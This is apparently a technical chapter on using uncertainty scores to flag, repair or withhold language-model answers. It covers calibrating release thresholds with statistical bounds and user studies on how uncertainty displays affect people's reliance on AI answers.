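Once a check has cast doubt on an answer, the program can try to correct it. Uncertainty scores help to decide which answers to correct, but they are much less useful for finding the right answer. *Can Uncertainty Metrics Guide Search?* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) tested six scores on three small open models, using 150 questions from each of four datasets. In one test, the model wrote several answers to each question, and the program chose the one with the lowest uncertainty. This generally beat a random choice but lost to a majority vote. Semantic entropy did best of the scores, choosing a right answer on 46% of maths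 problems and 72% of trivia questions, compared with 22% and 54% for stated confidence.

The scores did better in a second test, where the model reworked only its most uncertain answer. On two datasets, this improved accuracy almost as much as reworking the most common answer, with fewer attempts. On the other two, reworking every answer lowered accuracy, while reworking only the most uncertain one raised it slightly. The study has not been peer-reviewed, but the result makes sense, because a high uncertainty score is a reason to work further on a question even if a low one may mean only that the model strongly favors an answer.

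Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used disagreement to trigger a repair. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each answered 130 prompts five times. If a model's five answers to a prompt weren't all the same, the program sent the prompt again with an instruction to reason step by step. This happened in 99 of the 520 cases. Those 99 included 61 of the 101 errors, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%.

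The size of this gain probably won't carry over to other questions. At 92.3% accuracy, 40 errors remain, the same number as in the answers the program left alone. The repair must therefore have fixed all 61 other errors without making any right answers wrong, which is unlikely in practice. Arana and colleagues also point out that part of the gain may come from the step-by-step instruction, which the original prompts lacked.

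The 40 remaining errors occurred in cases where all five answers agreed. They made up 9.5% of those cases, and any repair triggered by disagreement would miss them. A repair can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, since 38 of the 99 unstable cases already had a right answer. It seems wise to accept a changed answer only if a document or another model supports it, and otherwise to treat the question as unsettled.

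### Answering less specifically

When the program's sampled answers disagree, it may still be able to give a broader answer that is right. If five of ten samples date the opening of the Musée d'Orsay to 1986, three to 1985 and two to 1987, "in the 1980s" is consistent with all of them. That is precise enough for someone who only wants to know whether the museum is older than the Eiffel Tower.

Jiang and colleagues automated this with a program that samples 100 answers and groups those with the same meaning. It builds a set by starting with the most common answer and adding the ones closest to it in meaning until the set covers a certain share of the samples. The program chooses that share using questions with known answers. A language model then writes a statement that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others.

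One test question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong. A broader version, which placed the birthplace in a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The broadest version, which gave the centre's location only as Ukraine, was right.

With this method, the small model Llama 3 8B made fewer false statements on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which answers 38.2% of the questions correctly. But the grading accepted any relevant statement that was consistent with the right answer, so the small model could score well by being vague. As its statements became broader, they carried steadily less information. The study didn't measure whether people found them useful.

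Whether a broader answer saves time depends on what the user has to decide. In the earlier example, ten samples about the Louvre's closing day were split between Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. "Monday or Tuesday" covers nine of the ten and includes the right answer. That is enough for a traveller who can go on Thursday, but one who is in Paris only on Monday and Tuesday still has to look it up. If all ten samples had been "Monday", the method would have left that wrong answer unchanged.

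The full procedure takes a lot of computation because of the 100 samples and the calls that sort and rewrite them. To reduce this, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the results so that it could rewrite a claim directly. The trained model was better than the untrained version at following instructions about how certain the rewritten claim should be.

### Waiting time and computing cost

Parallel calls take as long as the slowest one, while the times of calls that run one after another add up. Even in parallel, each added call makes a long wait more likely. If each call has a 5% chance of taking more than ten seconds, the chance that at least one of four does is 19%, assuming the delays are independent. A time limit lets the program go ahead with the answers that have arrived.

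A second stage delays only the answers that go through it. If it takes 10 seconds and handles 20% of answers, it adds an average of 2 seconds per question. A slow reasoning model such as Qwen3-8B, which can take a minute or more, may eliminate this advantage. A 60-second stage on 20% of answers adds an average of 12 seconds per question, while having a person check 10% of answers adds 9.

The table below compares three designs on the 1,000 questions from the running example. The uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.86 and flags 200 answers, including 56 of the 80 wrong ones. The second model takes 10 seconds. It is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and in 60% of those cases it gives the same wrong answer. Users spend 90 seconds checking each answer the program leaves to them.

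| Design | Model calls per question | Answers left to check | Wrong answers released without a flag | User time added per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty score alone | 1 | 200 | 24 | 18 seconds |
| Second model on flagged answers only | 1.2 | up to 79 | 41 | up to 9 seconds |
| Second model on every question, in parallel | 2 | 96 | 24 | about 9 seconds, plus any wait for the slower model |

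Using the second model only on flagged answers halves the added time, but it also releases 17 more wrong answers, because the second model makes the same mistakes and so appears to confirm them. Asking the second model every question avoids this and takes about the same user time, but needs almost one more call per question. That seems the better choice if the operator can afford the extra calls. Checking only flagged answers makes more sense for expensive steps such as retrieval or long reasoning. The figures for checking only flagged answers may be too favourable, since flagged questions are harder than average and the second model may do worse on them.

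Liu tested a protocol in which two models answer every question and two more join only if the first two disagree. It matched the accuracy of using all four models on every question, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024. The first two models disagreed on only 3% of grade-school maths problems but on 60–70% of AIME and GPQA problems, so the number of calls depends heavily on what users ask.

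Measuring uncertainty can use more tokens than repairing the answers. Arana and colleagues report that repairing only unstable answers used 737,865 tokens, 22.5% fewer than repairing every answer. If both totals include the five samples per prompt, the sampling took nearly 690,000 tokens and each repair took about 510. Asking every question once with the step-by-step instruction would then have used only about 264,000 tokens. A designer should try the better prompt on every question before using samples to decide which questions get it.

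A program can also start the compute-heavy stage, such as a search, before the first answer is ready. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2025) describes HalluciBot, a small classifier that predicts from the question alone whether GPT-3.5 will get it wrong under at least one of six wordings. Its predictions were right 69.5% of the time on new questions, compared with 59% for always predicting an error. That may still be good enough for deciding when to start a search early, because a false alarm wastes some computing but none of the user's time.

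## Setting the threshold for accepting an answer

Chow's rule sets the threshold for releasing an answer when each answer's probability of being right is known, but many scores only rank answers by how doubtful they are. A designer can still choose a threshold with a stated error rate by testing such a score on a calibration set, a set of questions with known answers used only for choosing the threshold. This works with any score, including stated confidence and semantic entropy.

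### Coverage and selective risk

The table shows how coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the error rate among released answers) change with the threshold. It lists ten invented answers from least to most uncertain. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is set at that answer's score, so that the protocol releases that answer and all those above it.

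| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers released, as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.11 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.15 | Right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.21 | Right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.30 | Right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.42 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
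| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Loosening the threshold generally increases both coverage and risk, but selective risk doesn't rise steadily. It jumps to 25% at the fourth answer, which is a confident error, and drops to 14% after the next three answers, which are right. The last column never falls, because any wrong answer accepted at a strict threshold is also accepted at a looser one.

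Selective risk is also an average, so it can stay low even when answers near the threshold are very doubtful. Suppose a protocol releases 600 answers, 3 of them wrong. If it released another 20, 5 of them wrong, its selective risk would be only 1.3%. Chow's rule would withhold those 20 answers unless a mistake were less than four times as bad as a lookup.

### An upper bound on the error rate

If 3 of 300 released answers in the calibration set are wrong, the observed selective risk is 1%. The true rate could easily be higher, since the sample may have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, allows for this. It is the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. For k errors among n released answers, the bound U solves

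P(at most k errors in n answers, if the error rate is U) = δ

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, here 5%. The solution is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and a spreadsheet can compute it with =BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 297) for 3 errors in 300. The result is about 2.6%, so the designer can claim a selective risk below 2.6% with 95% confidence, but not one of 1%.

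With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. Certifying a selective risk of 1% then takes 299 released answers, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Certifying 0.8%, a tenth of the 8% error rate in the running example, takes 373. A single error raises that number to 592.

A good protocol can easily fail a test this small. If its true selective risk is 0.4%, half the 0.8% target, it has only a 22% chance of releasing 373 answers without an error. A designer should therefore plan for a much larger set to certify the target.

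Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), but it is far too loose for low targets. For 3 errors in 300 it gives 8.1%, and certifying 1% would take about 15,000 released answers without an error. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compared the two bounds on TriviaQA questions with a target of 5%. They split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. For six of the seven models, the Hoeffding bound yielded no threshold in any split. The exact bound yielded one in every split for four of the models.

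### The procedure step by step

1. Collect questions at random from those the protocol's own users ask, and have someone establish the right answers. Don't use these questions to improve the prompt or to choose between scores.
2. Fix the target, δ and a short list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the results. Scores from an earlier batch of questions can suggest the candidates.
3. Run the whole protocol on every question, and record each answer's score and whether it is right.
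4. Sort the answers by score. For each candidate threshold, count the answers it would release (n) and the errors among them (k).
5. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound for each candidate, with δ/K in place of δ.
6. Choose the loosest candidate whose bound is no higher than the target. If none passes, the calibration set can't support the target with this score.

The next table applies these steps to the running example of 1,000 questions and 80 wrong answers. The score has an AUROC of about 0.86. There are five candidate thresholds, so each bound uses a δ of 1%.

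| Answers released | Wrong | Observed selective risk | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 450 | 5 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 650 | 12 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 900 | 39 | 4.3% | 6.2% |

With a target of 5%, the protocol can release 800 answers. With a target of 2%, no candidate passes, although three have an observed risk below 2%. Ten times as many questions with the same proportions of errors would lower the first bound from 2.8% to 1.1%. That is still slightly above a 1% target, even for a protocol that withholds 70% of its answers.

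### Correcting for several candidates

Dividing δ by K is necessary because each candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. With 20 candidates, this correction raises the bound for 3 errors in 300 from 2.6% to 3.9%, and certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 597 released answers without an error instead of 299. Testing fewer candidates therefore reduces the data needed.

Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds on multiple-choice science questions without the correction, with a target error rate of 10% and a δ of 5%. When they used a single threshold for all questions, the error rate in the test half exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of random splits, depending on the model. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the exact bound is valid for a set of any size. The uncorrected search and chance errors in the test half seem more likely causes.

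Testing the candidates in a fixed order avoids the correction for testing several thresholds. The program starts with a strict threshold, tests it at the full δ, and moves to looser ones until one fails. It then uses the last threshold that passed. That threshold misses the target only if the first one that is too loose passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The starting threshold has to release enough answers. If it releases only 50, that is too few to show an error rate below 1%, so the first test fails and the search ends.

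The COIN method, from Wang, Duan and colleagues' paper *COIN*, uses this kind of rule. Dong and Shinnou's method, CIC, is very similar. Their proof uses δ/K and a fixed list of candidates, but the program in their experiments tests every score in the calibration set at the full δ and continues after a failure. The proof therefore doesn't cover the thresholds they report.

### Limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions

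A protocol has to reduce effective risk, which depends on both selective risk and coverage. If the protocol releases 70% of answers with a selective risk of 1.1%, users receive wrong answers to about 0.8% of all questions. A designer can certify this share directly by counting the wrong answers that a threshold would release and dividing by the number of questions in the calibration set, including those whose answers it would withhold.

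This also simplifies the search. The number of questions is the same for every threshold, and loosening the threshold never reduces the number of wrong answers released, so the bound never falls as the threshold loosens. Once a threshold fails, all looser ones fail too, so the designer can test every score without dividing δ among the tests.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 questions and 80 wrong answers. To certify that wrong answers are accepted on at most 0.8% of questions, the threshold may release at most 3 of the 80. It must therefore catch 96% of the errors, although a tenfold cut requires catching only 90%. With 10,000 questions and 800 wrong answers, it may release about 65, so it must catch 92%. A protocol that withholds nearly every answer would also pass this test, so the designer has to report coverage alongside the certified share.

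### What the published methods guarantee

COIN and CIC are designed to give a high-probability guarantee. If 100 designers each calibrated a protocol on their own random sample with δ at 5%, about 95 or more would either get a threshold whose true error rate meets the target or find no threshold. Other methods guarantee only that the error rate meets the target on average over all the thresholds the designers might get, so an individual designer's threshold can miss it. The high-probability guarantee is the better choice for a designer who will use a single threshold for months.

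Even with this guarantee, a threshold that has passed isn't necessarily 95% likely to be safe. If a target is barely attainable, the samples that pass do so mostly by luck. In Dong and Shinnou's tests of Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a threshold passed at the 5% error target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the test error in those 14 averaged 5.5%.

An earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), aims for the average guarantee. Its rule amounts to choosing the loosest threshold for which

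(k + 1) / n ≤ target

With 3 errors in 300, this rule allows a target of 1.3% instead of 2.6%, and certifying a 1% target takes only 100 released answers without an error. But Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the rule can miss its target even on average.

The ten answers in the first table show how this can happen. With a target of 30%, the rule fails at each of the first six thresholds and passes at the seventh, where (1 + 1)/7 is 29%. Because the program keeps looking after each failure, a lucky run of right answers can make it choose a threshold past the safe range. In the counterexample, the scores fall into four bands with different error rates, the calibration set has 25 answers and the target is 20%. The actual error rate, calculated exactly, is about 20.8%. This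 disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that LEC misses its target by much in practice. On TriviaQA, LEC's error rates for four models were between 19.9% and 20.2%.

The replacement, SC-LEC, first uses a separate set of questions to find a threshold that keeps the error rate safely below the target. It can then use a second set to loosen the threshold and accept more answers, up to a limit that depends on how much room the first step left. The method is very cautious. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% target, its less strict version withheld 22% of the answers from Qwen2.5-32B, although the model got only 16% of the questions wrong and so could have answered them all within the target. The answers added in the second step were wrong 23% of the time, which the rule allows because the average error rate stays well below 20%.

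Wang and colleagues also compared SC-LEC with Learn then Test, a general approach that includes the δ/K procedure above. Learn then Test kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, and its high-probability guarantee applies to the threshold actually in use. So far, a designer has little practical reason to choose SC-LEC.

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) guarantees a limit on how often a set of answers will lack a right one. A set containing Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would count as a success for the question about the Louvre, because one of those days is right. The method finds the smallest number of samples that will include a right answer often enough, then removes the most uncertain samples. If at most 5% of questions may fail in the sampling step and at most 10% of the rest in the filtering step, at most 14.5% will fail overall. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, filtering cut the average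 set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

Such guarantees can become almost meaningless. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues let the answer set include a label that stands for every answer the model did not produce. A set with this label always contains the right answer, so their method tries to use the label as rarely as possible. Answer sets may help a person who is going to check anyway, but they don't determine when a protocol should release a single answer.

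| Method | What the guarantee covers | Type of guarantee | Answers kept in one test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COIN | Error rate among released answers | High probability | 85% of right answers (Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA, 15% target) |
| CIC | Error rate among released answers | High probability, if the program follows the proof | 96% of all answers (same model, test and target) |
| LEC | Error rate among released answers | Average, disproved by counterexample | 99.96% (Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA, 20% target), 64% (TriviaQA) |
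| SC-LEC, less strict version | Error rate among released answers | Average, provided the first step succeeds (95% probability) | 78% and 39% in the same two tests |
| SAFER | Whether a set contains a right answer | High probability, according to its developers, although the filtering rule controls only an average | Sets of 5.5 answers on average (Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA, 14.5% target) |

COIN's figure looks worse than CIC's partly because its developers counted a run as keeping nothing if the error rate in the test half exceeded the target. This scoring probably also explains why the looser Hoeffding bound often scored better than the exact one on CommonsenseQA. The Hoeffding bound leads to stricter thresholds, so fewer runs count as zero.

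In Dong and Shinnou's tests, Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a threshold set for a 5% target, it answered 62%, and 4.0% of those answers were wrong. Wrong answers therefore fell to about 2.5% of all questions, a 3.5-fold reduction, but looking up the other 38% at 90 seconds each would add an average of 34 seconds per question. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher initial error rate, 11.5%, but kept 72% of its answers, presumably because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones better. The lowest target tested was 5%, so these results don't show whether any score could support a 0.8% target.

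The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of TriviaQA questions wrong in Dong and Shinnou's tests and about 55% wrong in those of Wang, Ye and colleagues. The prompts and question selection differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the grading. Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer worded similarly enough to the reference, while Wang, Ye and colleagues required an exact match with one of the listed answers. A similarity test could well accept "The Louvre closes on Monday" when the reference has Tuesday. The answer key can also contain mistakes.

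### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and that the model and its settings stay the same. A protocol calibrated on travellers' questions about museums offers no guarantee for their questions about visas, because the error rate at a given score may change with the subject. Such a change can't be detected from the calibration data.

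A model update can have a similar effect even if the questions stay the same, because a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Changing the system prompt, the sampling temperature or the documents that the protocol searches can also shift the scores. The designer therefore has to treat a threshold as specific to the exact protocol it was chosen for.

The average can also hide a rare topic with many errors. Suppose that answers about opening hours make up 5% of released answers and 15% of them are wrong, while the rest have an error rate of 0.5%. The overall selective risk is about 1.2%, which meets a 1.5% target. If their share rises to 20% in the holiday season, the overall risk rises to 3.4%, although the model is no worse on either kind of question. Even before the change, people asking about opening hours got wrong answers far more often than the overall rate suggested.

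A calibration set of ordinary size will rarely reveal such a topic. Among 300 released answers, only about 15 would concern opening hours. Even if all 15 were right, the upper bound on the error rate for that topic would be 18%.

When Salem and colleagues simulated a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the permitted level in up to 47% of trials. A guarantee for the average user is therefore weak when that mix isn't stable.

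### Separate thresholds for groups of questions

One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Each group's guarantee then holds whatever the mix of groups, as long as the questions within the group don't change. For all G groups to meet the target together with 95% confidence, the designer has to divide δ by G. The table shows how many released answers, with no errors among them, this requires.

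| Target | One threshold, one group | 20 candidates, one group | 20 candidates, ten groups (answers per group) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 117 | 162 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 826 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 746 | 1,033 |

The correction requires fairly little extra data, but each group needs a separate sample. Even if no released answer is wrong, certifying an error rate of at most 0.8% in each of ten groups would take 10,330 released answers, or about 14,800 questions if coverage is 70%. Establishing the right answers would take about 740 hours at three minutes per question.

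Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a hierarchy, from all questions down to subjects and levels of difficulty. The program tries the threshold of the most specific group first. If that group has no certified threshold or the answer fails it, the program tries the next broader group, whose threshold comes from the calibration questions that the narrower groups left unanswered. The program can therefore still release some answers from a small group by using a broader group's threshold.

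Coverage fell most, by the 37 percentage points mentioned earlier, for Qwen3-4B on the science questions. About 11 of those points came from the correction for several groups, and most of the rest came from calibrating each group on its leftover questions. The error rate among released answers fell from 7.0% with a single threshold to 1.8%, far below the 10% target, so the method withheld many answers that the target would have allowed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, it withheld all of this model's answers.

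Salem and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions, but even 30 can be too few. With five groups and a target error rate of 10%, a group needs 44 released answers without an error to show that it meets the target. For a rare topic known to be risky, it may take less effort to skip calibration and always send the question to a search or a person. If 5% of questions are about opening hours and a lookup takes 90 seconds, looking up all of them adds an average of 4.5 seconds per question across all topics.

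### Recalibrating after a change

After a model update, the designer can run the old calibration questions through the new model and choose a new threshold. The right answers are already on file, so the main task is grading the new responses, though facts that change, such as opening hours, may need rechecking. Where a provider offers fixed model versions, the designer can keep the old one until the new threshold is ready. Salem and colleagues report that recalibration also restored the guarantee after a change in the prompt's wording.

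Recalibrating after the questions change takes more work, because someone has to collect new questions and establish their answers. Using a small new sample may also reduce coverage sharply, since a small sample gives a high upper bound on the error rate. Mixing in old questions makes the sample larger, but the guarantee then applies to the mixture, which may not match what users now ask.

The designer also has to notice the change. One sign, which takes no extra work to collect, is the share of answers that are flagged. If it has been 20% for months and suddenly reaches 30%, either the questions or the model has probably changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a model can become more confident in its errors without more of its answers being flagged.

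Checking a random sample of released answers is more direct, but it takes many checks to detect a rise in a low error rate. If the true rate is 0.8%, a monthly sample of 100 will contain three or more errors less than 5% of the time, so it would be reasonable to set an alarm at three errors. If the rate rose to 3%, this alarm would go off in only 58% of months. Larger samples would detect the change sooner. The designer can also check new or rare topics more often, as long as the overall error estimate corrects for their larger share of the sample.

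## Showing doubt to the user without slowing the work

A calibrated threshold determines which answers the protocol flags, but not what the user then sees. The program can withhold a flagged answer, or show it with a mark and let the user decide whether to accept it. If the answer is right, marking it delays the user less than withholding it, because the user can carry on. But a mark reduces effective risk only if people who see it on a wrong answer stop and check.

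Such marks cut wrong decisions by more than a third in one experiment, but produced no detectable gain in accuracy in another with more participants.

### What people do without a mark

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, describe two experiments from 2023. For the first, they recruited 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery service. The better car in each pair was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine and the others a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The first four pairs were easy for the model. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

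The AI group took 1.6 minutes per task, and the search group took 3.4. On the easy tasks, the AI group got 95% right and the search group got 92%. On the fifth task, 93% of the search group chose the right car, but only 47% of the AI group did.

Of the 51 people in the AI group, 27 got a wrong reply on the fifth task. All 27 chose the wrong car, and none asked again after seeing the reply. That is worse than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people followed about 80% of faulty answers. The AI group also rated its tool as no less reliable than the search group rated its own.

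Most people who chose the right car had asked differently. Eleven people sent four or more queries, enough to ask for each car's two measurements separately, and all eleven got accurate replies. A program could split a comparison into queries for single facts without any effort from the user.

The search group's results also suggest that the running example's figures for lookups, 90 seconds and a 5% error rate, are a little optimistic. For these comparisons, which needed four measurements, searching took more than twice as long and led to wrong choices 7% to 8% of the time.

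### Marking doubtful figures

The second experiment tested a remedy on 120 people. Everyone used the same AI tool, now running on GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-3.5. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a red background on each measurement that the model gave a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red marks, plus green ones on measurements above 50%. Each person compared three pairs of cars, and only the third pair was likely to produce errors.

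On the third task, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. Wrong decisions therefore fell from 74% to 47% and 42% respectively, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Accuracy on the two easy tasks was high in all three groups.

The marks worked mainly by making people ask again. In the two groups with marks, 31 people began the third task by asking for the whole comparison at once, and 15 of them sent a meaningful follow-up. In the plain-text group, 19 people began this way and only 2 followed up. So marks can make many more people check, but about half of the 31 still didn't.

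The paper's appendix shows that highlighting affected how long users took, although the abstract says it improved accuracy "without affecting other outcomes". Both groups with marks took longer on the third task than the plain-text group. On the easy tasks, the group with both colours was also slower (p = 0.04), while red marks alone caused no detectable slowing (p = 0.53). With about 40 people per group, a small delay could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result for red marks alone is what a protocol needs, because they added time mainly where there was something to check.

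The reduction would probably be smaller in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the third task so that the model's mistakes would usually be marked. If a score marked only 70% of errors and people responded to marks in the same way, the reduction factor would be 1.3 to 1.4. Second, they gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the third task, so anyone who asked again got the right figures, whereas a real model may well repeat its mistake.

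### A larger experiment without a gain

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a reply from GPT-4o mini, and four of the eight replies were wrong. Participants could open links in the reply or use a search panel beside it.

One group saw no sign of uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty figure for each step, and a fourth saw each word shaded red according to its token probability.

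| Display | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No uncertainty shown | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 55% | 77% | 62% |
| Figure for each reasoning step | 52% | 82% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 57% | 89% | 65% |

None of the displays changed accuracy or time by a statistically significant amount. The word-level shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but it did so about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

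The agreement rates above come from the paper's text. Its table instead puts agreement with wrong answers at 47.2% without marks and 58.3% with word-level shading, which would make the harm from shading look twice as large. The rates in the text seem safer to use because they average out to the overall agreement the paper reports, while the table's rate for the group without marks doesn't.

### How well the marks track errors

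One likely reason the results differ is the quality of the signal. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice had a label for the AI's confidence, which was high, medium or low. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high on right advice or low on wrong advice), misleading on seven (high on wrong advice or low on right advice) and medium on the remaining five.

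People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with helpful labels, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. The paper calls the two kinds of label calibrated and miscalibrated, but they actually differ in discrimination. The helpful labels correspond to a score with an AUROC of 1, and the reversed labels to one with an AUROC of 0. Real scores fall in between, so a designer shouldn't expect the full 20 points.

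The labels had a stronger effect on right advice than on wrong advice. Fregosi and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how readily people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. It was 0.46 with a high label and 0.14 with a low one, about a threefold difference. A similar ratio for how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice was 0.53 with a high label and 5.96 with a low one, an elevenfold difference.

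Low-confidence labels can therefore do a lot of harm when they are false alarms, and most of them are. In the running example, a score with an AUROC of 0.86 flags 200 answers, of which 144 are right. Users who reject those 144 answers without checking either fall back on a guess or spend time finding an answer they already had.

The medium label may have been a better compromise. It had the lowest ratio for wrong advice, 0.07, and a much lower ratio for right advice than the low label, 1.44. This only weakly supports mild wording, because each label appeared on different puzzles and everyone solved them in the same order. The paper doesn't report how long people took.

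Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores uncorrected, as a current system might. They note that such scores are often overconfident, and some participants complained that the AI's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. Scores that better separated correct answers from incorrect ones might have led to a different result.

### How much of the text to mark

The marks in the car experiment and the word-level shading in the medical experiment both came from token probabilities, so the source of the signal can't fully explain their different results. Only measurements could be marked in the car experiment, while any word could be shaded in the medical one. Token probabilities also reflect choices of wording, but a measurement has few synonyms, so a number marked in red is more likely to reflect doubt about a fact. Some participants in the medical experiment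 said the shading showed them where to look, but others called it "visual noise".

A third experiment with this signal, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), had a mixed result. It involved 400 people and two tasks: answering reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimating how many beans a jar held. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One version of the advice highlighted words in strong red if their probability was below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

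On the reasoning questions, highlighting made people better at rejecting wrong advice (p = 0.01) and didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted right advice. But their final accuracy was no better than with plain advice. On the jar questions, people with highlighting became less willing to adopt good advice in full (p = 0.02).

Highlighting what the user may need to change could work better than highlighting what the model rated as improbable. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and others on AI-written code, in which highlights based on how likely people were to edit the code helped more than highlights based on token probability. For factual answers, the equivalent would be to highlight claims that conflict with a second model's output or with a document.

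False alarms also become more common as replies get longer and more accurate. Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, 1% of claims are wrong, and a program marks 20% of claims as doubtful, including 70% of the wrong ones. The average reply then has four marks, and only about one mark in 29 is on an error. A user who checks a few marks will probably conclude that they mean nothing.

### Whether checking works

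An uncertainty mark can't help much if the user has no reliable way to act on it. In the car experiment, the obvious next step was to ask the tool again, and when people did, it gave the right figures. People answering the medical questions had links and a search panel, but the questions were hard enough that checking often didn't settle them. One participant reported verifying answers carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

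The simplest way to suggest an action is a standing disclaimer. Bo and colleagues tested one that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. It was the same on every answer, so it didn't show which ones were wrong. Yet on the reasoning questions, it was the only one of three remedies that improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04).

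That result needs confirmation. The disclaimer did not significantly improve accuracy and had no such benefit on the jar questions. The researchers also compared several remedies and measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. They expect people to learn to ignore a warning they see every time. A designer who already shows a disclaimer has no strong reason to remove it, but the disclaimer can't replace a flag.

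The third remedy was to give only the reasoning and leave out the final answer, so that people had to work out the conclusion themselves. This made them better at rejecting wrong advice on both tasks, but on the jar questions it also made them less willing to move toward good advice at all. It took significantly more time than plain advice, and the delay applies to right answers as well as wrong ones. This may suit a tutoring program, but it is a poor fit for someone who wants a quick answer.

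Expressing doubt in the first person adds only a few words, so it takes almost no extra time. Villavicencio and colleagues report that Kim, Liao and others found in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) that this opening made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal version, such as "there is uncertainty, but", had a weaker effect. The wording therefore matters, but a model that opened every reply this way would soon have the same problem as a standing disclaimer.

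A mark can also tell the user what may be wrong and how to check it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for long replies. It lists doubtful claims in order of priority, explains what may be wrong with each and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking another model. In a test, 18 people each checked two replies from the small model Qwen3-8B before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could check only five items in each reply. They used U-Lens for one reply and a simpler display for the other, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

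With U-Lens, people finished in 22.3 minutes on average, compared with 28.8 minutes with the labels. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on items without an error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Their judgements were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

The same scoring method supplied the sentence labels and most of the U-Lens marks, so the improvement came largely from how U-Lens selected and explained its targets. People spent about 4.6 minutes of total task time per real error checked with U-Lens, and about 8.9 minutes with labels. U-Lens is almost certainly no faster than using replies without verifying them, but the experiment didn't test this because every group saw marked replies.

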